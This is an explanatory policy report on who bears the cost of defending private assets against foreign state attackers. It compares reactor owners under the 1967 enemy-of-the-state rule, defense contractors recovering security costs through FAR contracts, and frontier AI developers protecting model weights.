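# Who pays for defense against state attackers: nuclear power, defense contractors and frontier AI

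## Why the cost of stopping a state attacker is disputed

Private companies own much of what a foreign government might want to steal or wreck in the United States. Utilities own nuclear reactors, defense firms hold weapons designs, and a few AI developers hold the weights of the most advanced AI models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run it. *Achieving Greater Homeland Security* (Kirschner, Levy and Cordes, 2008) cites a government estimate that the private sector owns 85 percent of the country's critical infrastructure.

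A state attacker is a foreign government's military, its intelligence service, or hackers acting at its direction. Keeping one out costs far more than keeping out thieves, and the United States has no single rule about who pays. Since 1967, the enemy-of-the-state rule has excused reactor owners from measures specifically meant to protect against attack by an enemy of the United States, while defense contractors recover security costs through their government contracts. For AI developers, the question is open. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the security of the leading developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Their proposal raises an older problem in economics, and most of the writing on that problem concerns terrorism, not foreign states.

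### What a state can do that a criminal cannot

State attackers hack, bribe and break in as criminals do, but mostly with more scale and patience, and they have a few methods that no gang has. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organization RAND, lists 38 ways to steal an AI model's weights and uses expert opinion to score how feasible each would be for attackers at five levels of capability. Eight were probably out of reach for the lowest three levels, which include ordinary hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists, but feasible for the top two.

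State attackers differ from others in the time and money they can devote to an attack. Most of the advanced hacking groups that RAND considered stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. The US Department of Defense alone set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and estimates for North Korea run from $400 million to $800 million. Much of this spending supports many operations at once. A flaw in a web browser might cost a newcomer $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has the tool can use it on the next target for far less. At the top of the range, planners imagine about a thousand specialists working for years on a single operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

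States can also use spies to bribe or blackmail an employee, or train someone to apply for a job at the company. This matters most when the secret is an idea rather than a file. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, some of the methods behind advanced AI can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, which no firewall can stop. States also have soldiers, and the list of 38 includes an armed break-in and a military takeover of the site.

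Motive also makes states harder to stop than criminal gangs. A gang has to make a profit, so a company can often deter it by making an attack unprofitable. A government may spend more on a theft than the stolen thing would sell for, because it wants the military advantage or wants to deny it to someone else. Heavy spending by the owner doesn't guarantee protection either. US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft had all invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. Owners therefore have some reason to fear a duty to stop states, since the cost of meeting it has no obvious limit.

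### Why a firm spends too little

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants a company's design. If the service steals it, the company loses $2 million in sales. The country loses $20 million, including the company's $2 million, because other firms also lose business and the armed forces must replace equipment that an enemy now understands. A $5 million security measure would prevent the theft.

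The measure costs 5 and would save the country 20, but it would save the company only 2. A manager who answers to shareholders will therefore reject it, without being careless or unpatriotic.

Economists call the other 18 an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who have no part in it. The economist Peter Orszag (2003), in *Statement of Peter R. Orszag to the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks*, applied the idea to homeland security and gave several reasons why a company's owners may lose even less than the company's own 2. Bankruptcy caps their loss. If the whole company is worth 2, an attack that does 200 of damage costs its owners no more than one that does 20, so they gain no more from preventing the larger attack than the smaller one. Owners may also expect a government rescue, as airlines received after September 11, 2001, and each dollar of expected aid reduces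 the loss they have reason to prevent by a dollar.

An attack by a state can cause the developer no private loss. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, gives the example of a foreign government that plants a backdoor in an AI system and saves it for a war, which leaves the developer's peacetime profits unchanged. Competition also weakens the incentive to spend on security. A developer that spends heavily while its rivals do not is at a disadvantage, so a security measure costs it more than the purchase price.

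More security is not always better. Romanosky (2019) says policy makers should aim to get firms to "optimize -- not minimize" security incidents by weighing the added cost of a measure against its added benefit. In the invented case, the theft was certain. If its chance is only one in four, the country's expected loss is 5, the same as the price of the measure, and below that chance nobody should buy it. The company loses at most 2, so the measure is not worth its price to the company however likely the theft is.

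Some people doubt that there is a large gap in practice between what companies do and what the national interest requires. In *Homeland Security and the Private Sector*, written for the Congressional Budget Office, Farmer (2004) allowed that businesses might already be doing enough, because the public sector may have the cheapest options. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) describe a similar argument for AI, that developers want to protect their intellectual property and reputations, and that many have the money and skill to do so unaided. But they question whether those incentives extend to defending against highly capable states, given how hard the companies are racing one another.

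The dispute is largely about how much harm a successful attack would do to society, which nobody can measure well. Estimates for reactors still vary widely after decades of study. Farmer reports a Brookhaven National Laboratory figure of nearly $60 billion in damage from a severe accident involving spent fuel, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses civilian reactors, called an overstatement. There is far less evidence about stolen AI models. Mitch and colleagues observe that there is little precedent for how a security lapse at a developer would harm society, so policy may depend on how officials perceive the risk.

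Even if everyone agrees on the numbers, the example shows only that somebody should buy the measure. The company would buy it if it faced a fine of more than 3 for going without, received a grant of more than 3, or had a customer willing to pay the difference. In each case the country ends up 15 better off than if the theft had gone ahead, but the parties can still disagree about how to divide the cost of 5.

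### Who can pay

There are six places where the cost can land.

| Who pays | How | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Profits fall | Shareholders pay 5 and avoid a loss of 2 |
| Its customers | The owner raises prices | Buyers pay up to 5 more in total |
| The government as buyer | Security goes into the price of what the government purchases | Taxpayers pay the part of the 5 that belongs to government work |
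| The government by direct payment | Grant, subsidy or tax credit | Taxpayers pay between 3 and 5 |
| The government in kind | Intelligence, police, troops | An agency spends its own budget to stop the theft |
| The victims | Nobody buys the measure | The company loses 2 and everyone else loses 18 |

Whether an owner can pass the cost on to its customers depends on its market. Regulated electric utilities can, because their approved rates cover what they spend on reliable service. A company in a competitive market usually cannot, though it may if a rule also raises its rivals' costs. Such a rule would not apply to foreign rivals, and Mitch and colleagues count this among the risks of strict requirements on American AI developers.

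The government can pay for a firm's security through its purchases only to the extent that it buys from that firm. This suits a firm that makes missiles for the Pentagon, but it does much less for an AI developer with mostly private customers. Congress can also fund security directly, whether or not the recipient sells to the government. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes appropriations for open-source programmers, small businesses and local utilities, who would not need federal contracts to receive the money.

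Help in kind is the least visible of the government's three ways to pay. An intelligence agency spends public money to produce a warning, but the company receives no check. IFP proposes that the National Security Agency and other agencies attack the defenses of important AI systems every quarter, using methods that commercial testers cannot reproduce. Any weaknesses they find would have to be fixed quickly. The government would pay for the testing, and the developer would presumably pay for the repairs.

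Victims of state attacks pay by default. Malware from Russia's 2017 NotPetya attack on Ukraine spread around the world. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2021) estimates that it affected tens of thousands of companies and cost some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. No legislature had decided that those companies should bear the cost.

Several parties often share the cost of security. At US airports the federal government does most of the screening, passengers and airlines each pay a fee toward it, and general tax revenue covers the rest. Kirschner and colleagues report that screening had an appropriation of $3.1 billion in fiscal year 2004, with about $1.8 billion coming from passengers and $319 million from airlines. That leaves roughly $1 billion for taxpayers, but the paper gives nearly $1.6 billion, which does not follow from its other numbers.

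### Four principles that give different answers

People who argue about this usually appeal to one of four principles, often without saying which.

One argument is that whoever creates the risk should pay. A company that builds a reactor near a city, or trains a model that foreign intelligence services want, has created a target and profits from it. Charging the company also affects how many targets get built. Farmer discusses fees or taxes on an industry's product for cases where less production would mean smaller losses, and Orszag makes the same point about skyscrapers, which would cost more to live in if their owners had to protect them. The obvious objection is that the foreign government creates the danger. Orszag also notes that the owners of existing buildings did not foresee the terrorist threat when they built, and that some people would think it unfair to charge them, whereas someone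 putting up a new building knows what to expect. AI developers seem more like the owners of new buildings, since they train new models all the time and know that states want them.

Another idea is that whoever benefits should pay. The ticket fee follows it by making only people who fly pay toward safe flying. This works when the beneficiaries are easy to find and charge. In the invented case, the company receives 2 of the 20 in avoided losses, so it would pay a tenth of the bill, or 0.5. The other 4.5 would fall on people across the country who may never have heard of the company, and the practical way to collect from all of them is a tax.

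A third principle is that whoever can defend most cheaply should act. Lawyers and economists call that party the least-cost avoider. This principle has the strongest efficiency argument because it keeps the total cost down, whoever pays. Farmer thinks the government is likely to have the advantage in work it already does, such as intelligence gathering, law enforcement (including the screening of employees) and research. The owner knows its own buildings, staff and software, and can often change them more cheaply than an outsider could. Against a state attacker, the government has the advantage in some tasks, since no private firm can run agents inside a foreign intelligence service or lawfully fight off a commando raid with anti-aircraft missiles. But the principle doesn't settle who should pay. If a federal agency could stop the theft for 3 and the company would need 5, the agency should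 do it, but Congress could still make the company pay.

The fourth principle treats protection from foreign enemies as national defense, whose cost all taxpayers share. Defense is a public good because protecting one person doesn't reduce anyone else's protection, and people who haven't paid can't be excluded. Orszag wrote that a major terrorist attack undermines the nation's sovereignty just as an invasion would, and the comparison fits a state attacker even better. A foreign government that steals a weapons design from a company is acting against the United States, not just the company. On this view, taxpayers should pay to protect the company, just as they pay for the navy that protects coastal towns.

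If the government subsidized this defense, taxpayers would pay to guard an asset whose earnings go to shareholders. Orszag, who favored minimum standards combined with compulsory insurance and outside inspections, listed four dangers in subsidies. Firms may buy needlessly expensive protection, lobby to widen what qualifies, or take money for things they would have done anyway, and the whole population pays, which he called debatable in both fairness and feasibility. He also testified against tax incentives for private firms' security costs (Orszag 2004, *Homeland Security*). These objections are strongest for ordinary locks and cameras, which a firm needs against burglars anyway, and weaker for measures needed only against a foreign military.

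### Excusing, reimbursing and supplying

People who say that stopping foreign governments is "the government's job" may mean any of three arrangements, which would affect the company in the invented case quite differently.

The government can excuse the company from a duty to take a protective measure, as the enemy-of-the-state rule does. The company then will not buy the measure, for the reason already given. The excuse costs the Treasury nothing when it takes effect and appears in no budget, but it also provides no defense. Defending the site takes a separate government decision and funding. Without them, whoever the attack harms bears the 20.

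The government can instead require a measure and reimburse the company for it. The company chooses the supplier and is responsible if the theft succeeds anyway, but it passes on some or all of the cost of 5, as in contract cost recovery. Because the company chooses the measure without bearing its full cost, the government needs auditors, or the cost may rise from 5 to 8. Reimbursement also requires a way to deliver the money, and a company without a government contract cannot use contract cost recovery.

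The government can also do the job itself. Federal officers guard the site or counterintelligence agents catch the planted employee, and the agency's budget covers the expense. In return, the company gives up some control, because the agency decides how many people to send and when to withdraw them, and may insist on access to places the company would rather keep private. The government may still charge for protection, as it does with the security fee that airline passengers pay. The company may also keep some duties of its own. For example, an agency may warn a company that a foreign intelligence service is after its design, and the company may still have to change the locks at its own expense.

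## Defense contractors recover security costs through contracts, 1950s onward

Firms that hold military secrets have the longest history of being reimbursed for security. A cleared contractor is a company that the US government has approved to hold classified information, such as the design of a radar. The company hires guards, builds vaults, installs alarms and employs the people who run its security program. It then recovers some or all of the money through the prices it charges and the bills it submits under its government contracts. No agency gives it a separate grant for security, so how much it recovers depends on the kinds of contracts it has.

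Contractors' duty to protect classified information comes from presidential orders. President Eisenhower issued one on classified information in industry in February 1960, and in January 1993 President George H. W. Bush set up the National Industrial Security Program, which covers contractors, licensees and grantees that receive classified information. The Secretary of Defense issues the program's operating manual, with the agreement of the officials responsible for energy, nuclear regulation, intelligence and homeland security. Under the regulation that implements these orders, as reproduced by the contracting software seller SamSearch, the Defense Department and the agencies that use its security services fill in a form telling each contractor what to protect. They also list every company site, including subcontractors' sites, that will handle the information.

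These documents create costs but do not specify how to divide them. Contractors and agencies do that under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, and mainly under Part 31, which covers contract costs.

### What a contractor may charge for

FAR 31.205-29, *Plant protection costs*, is a single sentence that lets a contractor charge for items such as the wages, uniforms and equipment of its guards, depreciation on protective assets, and necessary "expenses to comply with military requirements". Because of depreciation, the firm recovers the price of an asset such as a vault in yearly shares over its useful life, rather than all at once in the year of purchase.

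*Plant Protection Costs* (2012), a blog post on government contracting, dates the provision to 1959 but cites no document. The FAR took effect in 1984, so a 1959 provision must have started in an earlier rulebook. The date is plausible, because the Defense Department issued a full set of cost principles in its own procurement regulation in 1959. The blogger was surprised that anyone had thought the rule necessary, since the government had always accepted that contractors must protect their plants.

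In 2025 the government began rewriting the whole FAR in plainer language. *Part 31—Contract Cost Principles and Procedures* (2025), a marked-up comparison by the law firm Schwabe, shows that the new rule opens with "Allowable plant protection costs include" and lists the same three items as the old one. The change is stylistic, and both lists are open-ended, so a firm can argue for protective costs that neither mentions.

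The new wording is in use but not yet permanent. Virtually all agencies had adopted it by June 2026 through class deviations, which are formal permissions to depart from the official regulation, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking To Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The council that maintains the FAR then began turning the new text into permanent rules. Part 31 was not in the June batch (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026) or among the 16 parts in the September batch (Wiley, *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, 2026). Wiley, a law firm, expected the last batch before the end of the year. On November 9 a White House budget official told a conference that the rewrite was still "in the middle of being completed" (MeriTalk, *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems*, 2026).

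Other cost rules reduce what a firm can recover under the plant protection rule. A firm that borrows to build a vault cannot charge the interest, although a separate allowance, called cost of money, partly compensates it for the capital it has tied up. If the firm later loses its classified work and tears the vault out, it generally cannot charge for restoring the building. Schwabe's comparison lists two exceptions to the restoration rule, for damage caused by removing government property and for extra costs that both sides agreed on beforehand.

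### Allowable, reasonable and allocable

A cost is allowable if federal rules permit a contractor to charge it to government contracts. To be allowable, a cost on the plant protection list must also be reasonable and allocable, follow the applicable accounting standards and fit the terms of the contract, according to the *FAR Cost Principles Guide* (2004), which sets out successive versions of the rules.

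A reasonable cost is no more than a prudent person would pay in a competitive business. Until 1987 the rules did not settle who had to prove that a cost was reasonable. Since then, costs have not been presumed reasonable. If the contracting officer (the official who manages the contract for the government) challenges a cost after reviewing the facts, the contractor must show that it is reasonable. The officer considers whether the cost is ordinary and necessary for the business, and whether the contractor has raised costs by departing from its usual practices.

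This test justifies spending on protection against burglars more easily than against spies, since a prudent firm has little commercial reason to pay for stopping a foreign intelligence service. To justify that cost, a contractor can instead cite the military requirements named in the plant protection rule. It can also cite its responsibilities to the government and the public, which count toward reasonableness.

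A cost is allocable to a contract if at least part of it belongs to that contract. The firm may have incurred the cost specifically for the contract, or the cost may benefit both the contract and other work, in which case the firm divides it between them in reasonable proportion. A cost may also be allocable because it is necessary to running the business as a whole.

The blog post *Plant Protection Costs* observes that disputes over plant protection are usually about whether a cost can be charged to a particular contract. In one case, a ship repairer posted an extra guard at its gate during a strike. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes between the military and its suppliers, ruled that the firm could not charge the guard to a repair contract because the ships had their own guards. Nobody disputed that guards were a proper expense. The post predicted that auditors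 would push more security costs onto firms' other customers as those costs grew after September 11, 2001.

Auditors also look for double charging. A firm that bills one contract directly for the guards at its vault cannot also bill that contract for a share of the cost of similar guards elsewhere. Auditors check the firm's records too, because the contracting officer may refuse all or part of any cost that the firm has not adequately documented.

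### A worked example

A direct cost belongs to a single contract, like the wages of an engineer who works on nothing else. Shared expenses, such as the wages of guards at the main gate, go into an indirect cost pool, which the firm spreads over all its work using a percentage rate.

A hypothetical firm has $200 million a year in direct costs. Of this, $100 million is for cost-reimbursement contracts, under which the government pays the firm's actual allowable costs. Another $60 million is for fixed-price contracts, whose price does not rise when the firm's costs do, and the remaining $40 million is for commercial customers. The firm also spends $10 million a year on security, which it spreads across its direct costs at a rate of 5 percent, or 5 cents per dollar.

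The table also shows that if new requirements add $4 million a year after the firm has signed its contracts, the pool rises to $14 million and the rate to 7 percent.

| Type of work | Direct cost | Security at 5% | Security at 7% | Increase | Who bears the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-reimbursement | $100m | $5m | $7m | $2m | The government |
| Fixed-price | $60m | $3m | $4.2m | $1.2m | The firm, unless the price goes up |
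| Commercial | $40m | $2m | $2.8m | $0.8m | The firm, or its customers if it can raise prices |
| Total | $200m | $10m | $14m | $4m | |

The first $5 million is the simplest part. During the year, the firm bills its cost-reimbursement contracts at a provisional rate. After the year ends, it reports its actual costs, a company official certifies the final rate, and government auditors can examine that rate before the two sides settle the difference. These contracts usually have a cost ceiling, so recovering the additional $2 million also depends on room under the ceiling or on the agency adding funds.

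On fixed-price work, the firm recovers the $3 million only if it included that much in its prices. Officials may examine the firm's costs when they negotiate, but under Part 31 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the official text of the rewrite, the final price reflects agreement only on the total. The contract therefore has no separate security amount that anyone could later check to see whether $3 million was enough. If competition forced the firm to allow for a rate of only 4 percent, it recovers $2.4 million and loses $0.6 million.

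The firm is responsible for the $2 million on commercial work, and the accounting rules stop it from moving the cost elsewhere. If it left the commercial work out of the calculation, the rate would be 10 divided by 160, or 6.25 percent, and it would recover $6.25 million through its cost-reimbursement contracts. But once the firm has an accepted base for spreading its costs, it may not remove parts of that base. It also may not charge a loss on one contract to another, so it cannot recover losses on fixed-price work through cost-reimbursement contracts.

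The result depends heavily on how the firm allocates the cost. If the additional $4 million pays for a vault that serves a single cost-reimbursement contract, and the firm normally charges such costs directly to the contract, the government pays all of it. If the same vault serves a single fixed-price contract, the firm risks bearing all $4 million until the price changes.

### When the government changes the requirements

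The firm's best hope of recovering the $1.2 million is a standard clause, *52.204-2 Security Requirements*, which applies to contracts that involve access to classified information. It requires the contractor to follow its security agreement and the program's manual, including revisions that the government notifies it of. If the government changes the classification or security requirements under the contract after the contract date, and the change affects security costs, the contract is subject to an equitable adjustment, which raises or lowers the price to reflect the effect of the change.

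To use the clause, the firm has to show that the government changed a contract requirement after the contract date and that the change raised the firm's costs. It gets nothing for guards it hired on its own judgment, even after a warning from counterintelligence officers, unless the government also required the guards. Higher wages for existing guards don't count either. If only $45 million of the firm's $60 million in fixed-price work is classified, the clause covers at most 2 percent of the $45 million, or $0.9 million, and the firm pays the other $0.3 million itself.

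A general revision of the manual is a harder case, because it affects every contractor at once and raises shared costs. The clause requires the contractor to follow such revisions and grants an adjustment for changed requirements. Together, these provisions favor the contractor. The contractor would still have to trace part of a company-wide expense to the contract in question, and agencies can dispute the tracing.

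Subcontractors have similar protection, since the main contractor must put much the same terms into subcontracts that involve classified information. The stranded cost also shrinks as fixed-price contracts end, because the firm can price their replacements at 7 percent. A rival with lower overhead may underbid it, though.

The clause may soon have a different number, because the council is considering moving every rewritten clause to a new series. The rewritten FAR moves the security requirements from Part 4 to Part 40, according to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*.

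### What the government pays for directly

The government pays for the background investigations of contractor employees who need security clearances and for the inspectors who visit cleared facilities. For most agencies, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out the investigations and inspections. The contractor pays the staff who collect the forms and prepare for inspections, and it pays to fix any problems the inspectors find. It also pays the wages of new employees who cannot start classified work until their clearances arrive. Most of the contractor's expenses for this work go into the same shared pools as the cost of guards.

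Estimates of the program's cost to industry are rough. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system at the National Archives, put it at about $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year for fiscal years 2010 through 2012. The office estimated these totals from a sample of companies that volunteered cost data to the Defense Department's industrial security agency. The sample had four groups, based on how complex the companies' security requirements were. The office did not break the figure down into guards, vaults or computer security, because companies keep their accounts differently from agencies.

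The office estimated that the government spent roughly $10 billion to $11 billion a year protecting its own classified information in the same period, excluding the main intelligence agencies, whose figures were secret. Industry's figure was about a tenth as large, but companies charged much of that spending back to the government, so it overstates what they ultimately paid. The industry total is also uncertain because it comes from a volunteer sample, and firms with well-organized security accounts were probably the most willing to share them. These figures are too old and too uncertain to show what protecting any particular company would cost today.

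### Sites the government owns

At a government-owned, contractor-operated site, the government pays for the facility and a private organization runs it. The best-known examples are the Department of Energy's three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The model dates from the Second World War, when the University of California agreed to run Los Alamos for the Manhattan Project.

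The operator recovers its allowable costs and earns a fee. Nearly all the work is for the government, so there is hardly any commercial business to bear part of the cost of the guards. If the imaginary firm's $10 million in security costs were at such a site, the government would pay all of it, plus the additional $4 million. The operator doesn't have to build a vault before it wins the contract, because the government owns the vault, which stays at the site when the operator changes.

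Security spending is also easier to see at the weapons sites, because Congress funds it through a separate budget line, Defense Nuclear Security, while the security costs included in a missile's price are not reported anywhere. The department decides what the sites must protect against, including which attackers they must be able to defeat, and pays for the security this requires.

Even when the government pays all of a contractor's security costs, protection can still fail if officials don't oversee it closely. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reached the outside wall of a building that stored highly enriched uranium. The Department of Energy's inspector general found broken cameras and a slow response to alarms. Some federal officials had known about the maintenance problems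 but thought they should leave such matters to the contractors. The department later cut the operator's fee.

The model is available only where the government owns the site and wants nearly everything it produces. Ordinary defense companies with commercial customers usually recover security costs through their contracts, an arrangement with three well-known weaknesses.

### Payment in proportion to government work

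Because recovery depends on the government's share of a firm's business, it may be too small to change what the firm does. In the invented case from the previous section, the measure cost $5 million and would save the company $2 million. A company would buy it voluntarily only if it recovered at least 60 percent of the cost, leaving no more than $2 million to pay itself. The firm in the example is certain to recover 50 percent, so it would have to pay $2.5 million and would refuse unless a rule or contract required the measure. A firm with only a tenth of its work under cost-reimbursement contracts would have to pay $4.5 million.

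Defenders of the system reply that whoever benefits should pay, and that the guards at the gate also protect the firm's commercial work. This argument is persuasive for gates and badges, but weaker for measures needed only against foreign intelligence services, because buyers of the firm's civilian products gain little from those measures.

The accounting rules partly solve this problem by letting a firm charge a security measure directly to the classified contract that needs it, or put its classified work on a separate site with a separate cost pool. If the example firm moved its commercial work elsewhere and the $10 million protected only the government site, the government contracts would properly carry all of it, at 6.25 percent. But this works only when the firm can separate the secret from the rest of its business, which it can't do if the thing a foreign government wants is also the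 firm's main commercial product.

### Weak reasons to economize

Reimbursement can also lead a firm to buy too much security. Suppose a measure costs $5 million and would prevent $3 million of harm to the country, including $1 million to the company. A company that recovers 90 percent of the cost pays only $0.5 million to avoid $1 million of harm, so it comes out $0.5 million ahead by buying the measure, while the country as a whole is $2 million worse off.

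Several things limit this. Federal law forbids contracts that set a firm's profit as a percentage of its actual costs, so hiring more guards does not automatically raise profit. Contracting officers can challenge unreasonable costs. When they review the fees of outside consultants, they must consider whether the firm's volume of government work influenced its decision to spend the money. Competition also discourages spending, because a high overhead rate makes a firm's bids more expensive. Few firms recover all their security costs. If the example firm cuts its security spending by $1 million, the government gets $0.5 million of the savings and the firm keeps the rest, at least until it prices its next fixed-price contracts.

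The pressure to keep overhead down also discourages useful security. A firm that does more than the manual requires raises its overhead rate, and a rival that does only the minimum can underbid it. Competition therefore pushes firms toward that minimum, whether or not it would stop a state attacker. The government can correct this by raising the minimum for every firm, and it then pays much of the cost.

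### Spending before the contract

A firm often needs security in place before it has a contract to charge for it. An agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the firm for clearance, and the government will not approve it to store classified information until it can protect that information. The firm pays nothing for the clearance to be processed, but it does have to pay for the vault.

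The rule on precontract costs helps a little. A firm may charge costs from before the contract if it incurred them directly because of the negotiations, in anticipation of the award, and had to do so to meet the delivery schedule. The government treats these costs as though the firm had incurred them after the contract began. A firm that loses the competition has no contract to charge. If it has other government work, it can include some of the expense in its pool of shared costs, but a newcomer has no other government contracts through which to recover the money.

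Depreciation lets a new contractor recover part of what it spends on security before winning work. Suppose a newcomer builds a $6 million vault that will last ten years, at $0.6 million a year, and wins its first contract two years later. It has lost the $1.2 million of depreciation from those two years. If the contract reimburses the vault's full yearly cost and lasts three years, the firm gets back $1.8 million. Recovering the remaining $3 million depends on winning more work. An established contractor with a dozen contracts faces much less risk on the same vault, which gives it an advantage over newcomers unrelated to the quality of its products.

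Recent federal changes would shift more of the risk onto contractors. In July 2026 the FAR council revised its text on contract types to carry out an executive order that favors fixed-price contracts, according to Wiley's running account, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026). If the example firm's cost-reimbursement work fell from $100 million to $50 million and its fixed-price work rose by $50 million, the government would automatically reimburse only $1 million of the additional $4 million. Recovery of another $2.2 million would depend on price adjustments.

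A government memorandum also proposes market-based pricing in defense contracts, less use of the government's special accounting standards and more selective audits, according to Legal 500's *Rethinking CAS* (2026). Many of the memorandum's provisions still need new regulations or laws. When officials base a price on the market, they do not examine the seller's costs, and they may not know how much security they are buying.

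## Reactor owners are excused from defending against foreign enemies, 1957 to 1968

An electric utility sells most of its power to homes and businesses, so it has no large government contract to cover the cost of defending a reactor against a foreign military. In 1957 Congress capped reactor owners' liability for nuclear accidents. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed civilian reactors until the NRC took over in 1975, adopted the enemy-of-the-state rule, which excused owners from defending against attacks by foreign enemies. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1968.

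The government wanted private companies to build reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had ended its monopoly on nuclear materials, but companies hesitated because nobody knew how large the claims after an accident might be. According to a contractor group's account published by the Department of Energy (2021), Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability, because industry might otherwise have pulled out.

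### A Miami lawyer and the Turkey Point reactors

Early in 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, a swampy, unpopulated site on Biscayne Bay about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, an attorney who lived in Miami, asked to take part in the licensing hearing because he feared a bombing raid from Cuba. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), he argued that Cuba was close, had a Communist government and had a leader he considered unstable. He was worried about the period from 1970 to 2011, when the company expected to run the reactors, and didn't claim that an attack was likely in 1967.

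The AEC could not license a reactor if it thought the license would harm "the common defense and security" or "the health and safety of the public". Siegel argued that the AEC could not judge either without evidence about enemy attack.

On February 10, 1967, the hearing board heard arguments about whether to admit Siegel. It admitted him, and four days later it asked the AEC whether enemy attack was a proper subject for the hearing. The AEC told the board not to consider the subject and enclosed a proposed rule, which it had approved on February 9, the day before the board met. The timing suggests that Siegel's request prompted the rule, and Deinken's mid-1970s law review note, *Malevolent Acts and Nuclear Power*, also credits the Siegel case. The AEC maintained that it was only writing down its established practice.

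Siegel offered no witnesses or evidence at the main hearing. He tried to raise enemy attack in cross-examination, but the board sustained objections to his questions. It then approved the construction permits, stating that it had not considered enemy action. On August 4 the AEC rejected his appeal.

Siegel had also written to the AEC in March to oppose the proposed rule and ask for a formal hearing. The AEC refused the hearing but offered him a meeting with its director of regulation, which he did not take up. The AEC adopted the rule on September 19, effective October 26. Siegel, acting as his own lawyer, challenged both the permits and the rule in court.

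### What the rule covers

The rule is section 50.13 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.13). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) contains the current text, a single sentence that has not been amended since. An applicant for a license to build and run a nuclear facility, or for a change to that license, "is not required to provide for design features or other measures" to protect against attack by an enemy of the United States or the use of American weapons in the country's defense. Design features would include a thicker roof, and other measures could include anti-aircraft guns. An owner may still install either voluntarily.

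Reactor owners are excused only from measures "for the specific purpose of protection" against those dangers. They must still build a containment, a massive steel and concrete shell that holds in radioactive material after an accident, even though it would also resist some bombs. They would not have to build a second shell that was useful only against bombs. The AEC pointed out that the containment and the systems for shutting a reactor down quickly would help in an attack, although nobody had designed them for one.

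An armed guard may stop a vandal, a former employee with a grudge or a foreign commando. If the regulator requires the guard because of the vandal, the exemption for foreign enemies does not excuse the owner, even though the guard also makes the commando's job harder. The regulator could also require protection against a well-armed domestic gang, which would give the plant much of what it needs against foreign soldiers. The wording therefore lets the regulator set demanding rules about other attackers, and the NRC later did so in its design basis threat, the description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat.

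The rule does not define "enemy of the United States". The AEC treated the Cuban attack that Siegel feared as an enemy attack, although Congress had not declared war on Cuba, so a country can evidently count as an enemy for planning purposes in peacetime. But Siegel feared a bombing raid, which would itself have been an act of war. His case therefore does not settle whether "enemy" covers a government that secretly sabotages one plant while maintaining trade and diplomatic relations with the United States.

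An enemy can be "a foreign government or other person", so the excuse extends beyond armies. A saboteur paid by a hostile government clearly fits, but a domestic radical with no foreign ties is harder to describe as an enemy of the United States. In April 1974, in a case involving Consolidated Edison, an AEC appeal board nevertheless read the rule as excusing owners from designing plants against malicious attackers of any allegiance or motive. Deinken called this an expansion of the Siegel decision.

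Owners still had to protect their plants against "industrial sabotage" under the AEC's separate security regulations, but that term excluded attacks by an enemy of the United States. They had to add fences, locks and alarms, but did not have to design the plant itself to resist sabotage. The NRC reconsidered what the enemy rule meant in 2007, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, had made the question urgent.

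The rule covers "attacks and destructive acts, including sabotage" but does not mention theft. The court in Siegel's case thought Congress did want the AEC to protect nuclear materials against loss or diversion, and to keep materials and classified information from people disloyal to the United States. An owner could hardly use the rule to excuse a failure to stop a foreign agent from stealing its fuel. The distinction between theft and destruction matters for any company that holds something a foreign government would rather copy than destroy.

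The part about American weapons covers their "use or deployment" in connection with US defense activities. For example, an owner had no duty to prepare for an Air Force missile that was fired at an incoming bomber and landed on the reactor. This part does not mention an enemy, so it would also seem to cover a bomb that a US aircraft drops by mistake on a training flight. Without this provision, an applicant might have had to show that its plant could survive a hit from US weapons.

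The Nuclear Regulatory Commission included nearly the same words in 10 CFR 52.10, *Attacks and destructive acts* (2007). The two sections belong to different licensing routes. Under Part 50, an owner obtains a construction permit and then an operating license, according to Power Magazine. Part 52 offers a combined license and lets companies seek approval of a standard design in advance. Section 52.10 covers applicants for approval of a design or a site, so a firm that designs reactors but never owns one is excused as well.

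### The AEC's three reasons

The AEC defended its policy in the August 1967 order and again in the notice published with the final rule. It argued that nobody, least of all a civilian company, could predict the form of an enemy attack and design against it. It wrote that protection against the whole modern arsenal was "simply not practicable".

This argument is persuasive for nuclear missiles and fleets of bombers, but much less so for four people with explosives. The rule excuses owners from specific measures against either if an enemy sent them. The AEC later argued that preventing attacks would turn plants into armed camps. Deinken replied that the AEC was ignoring sabotage, theft and extortion, which were more likely than an invasion, and that designers could make them harder without soldiers. A 1973 industry standard already recommended few openings in buildings, landscaping that did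 not block the guards' view, and checking where vital pipes and cables ran. Such measures are easiest to include before construction, but the AEC did not ask for a security plan until the owner applied for an operating license, when the plant was nearly complete.

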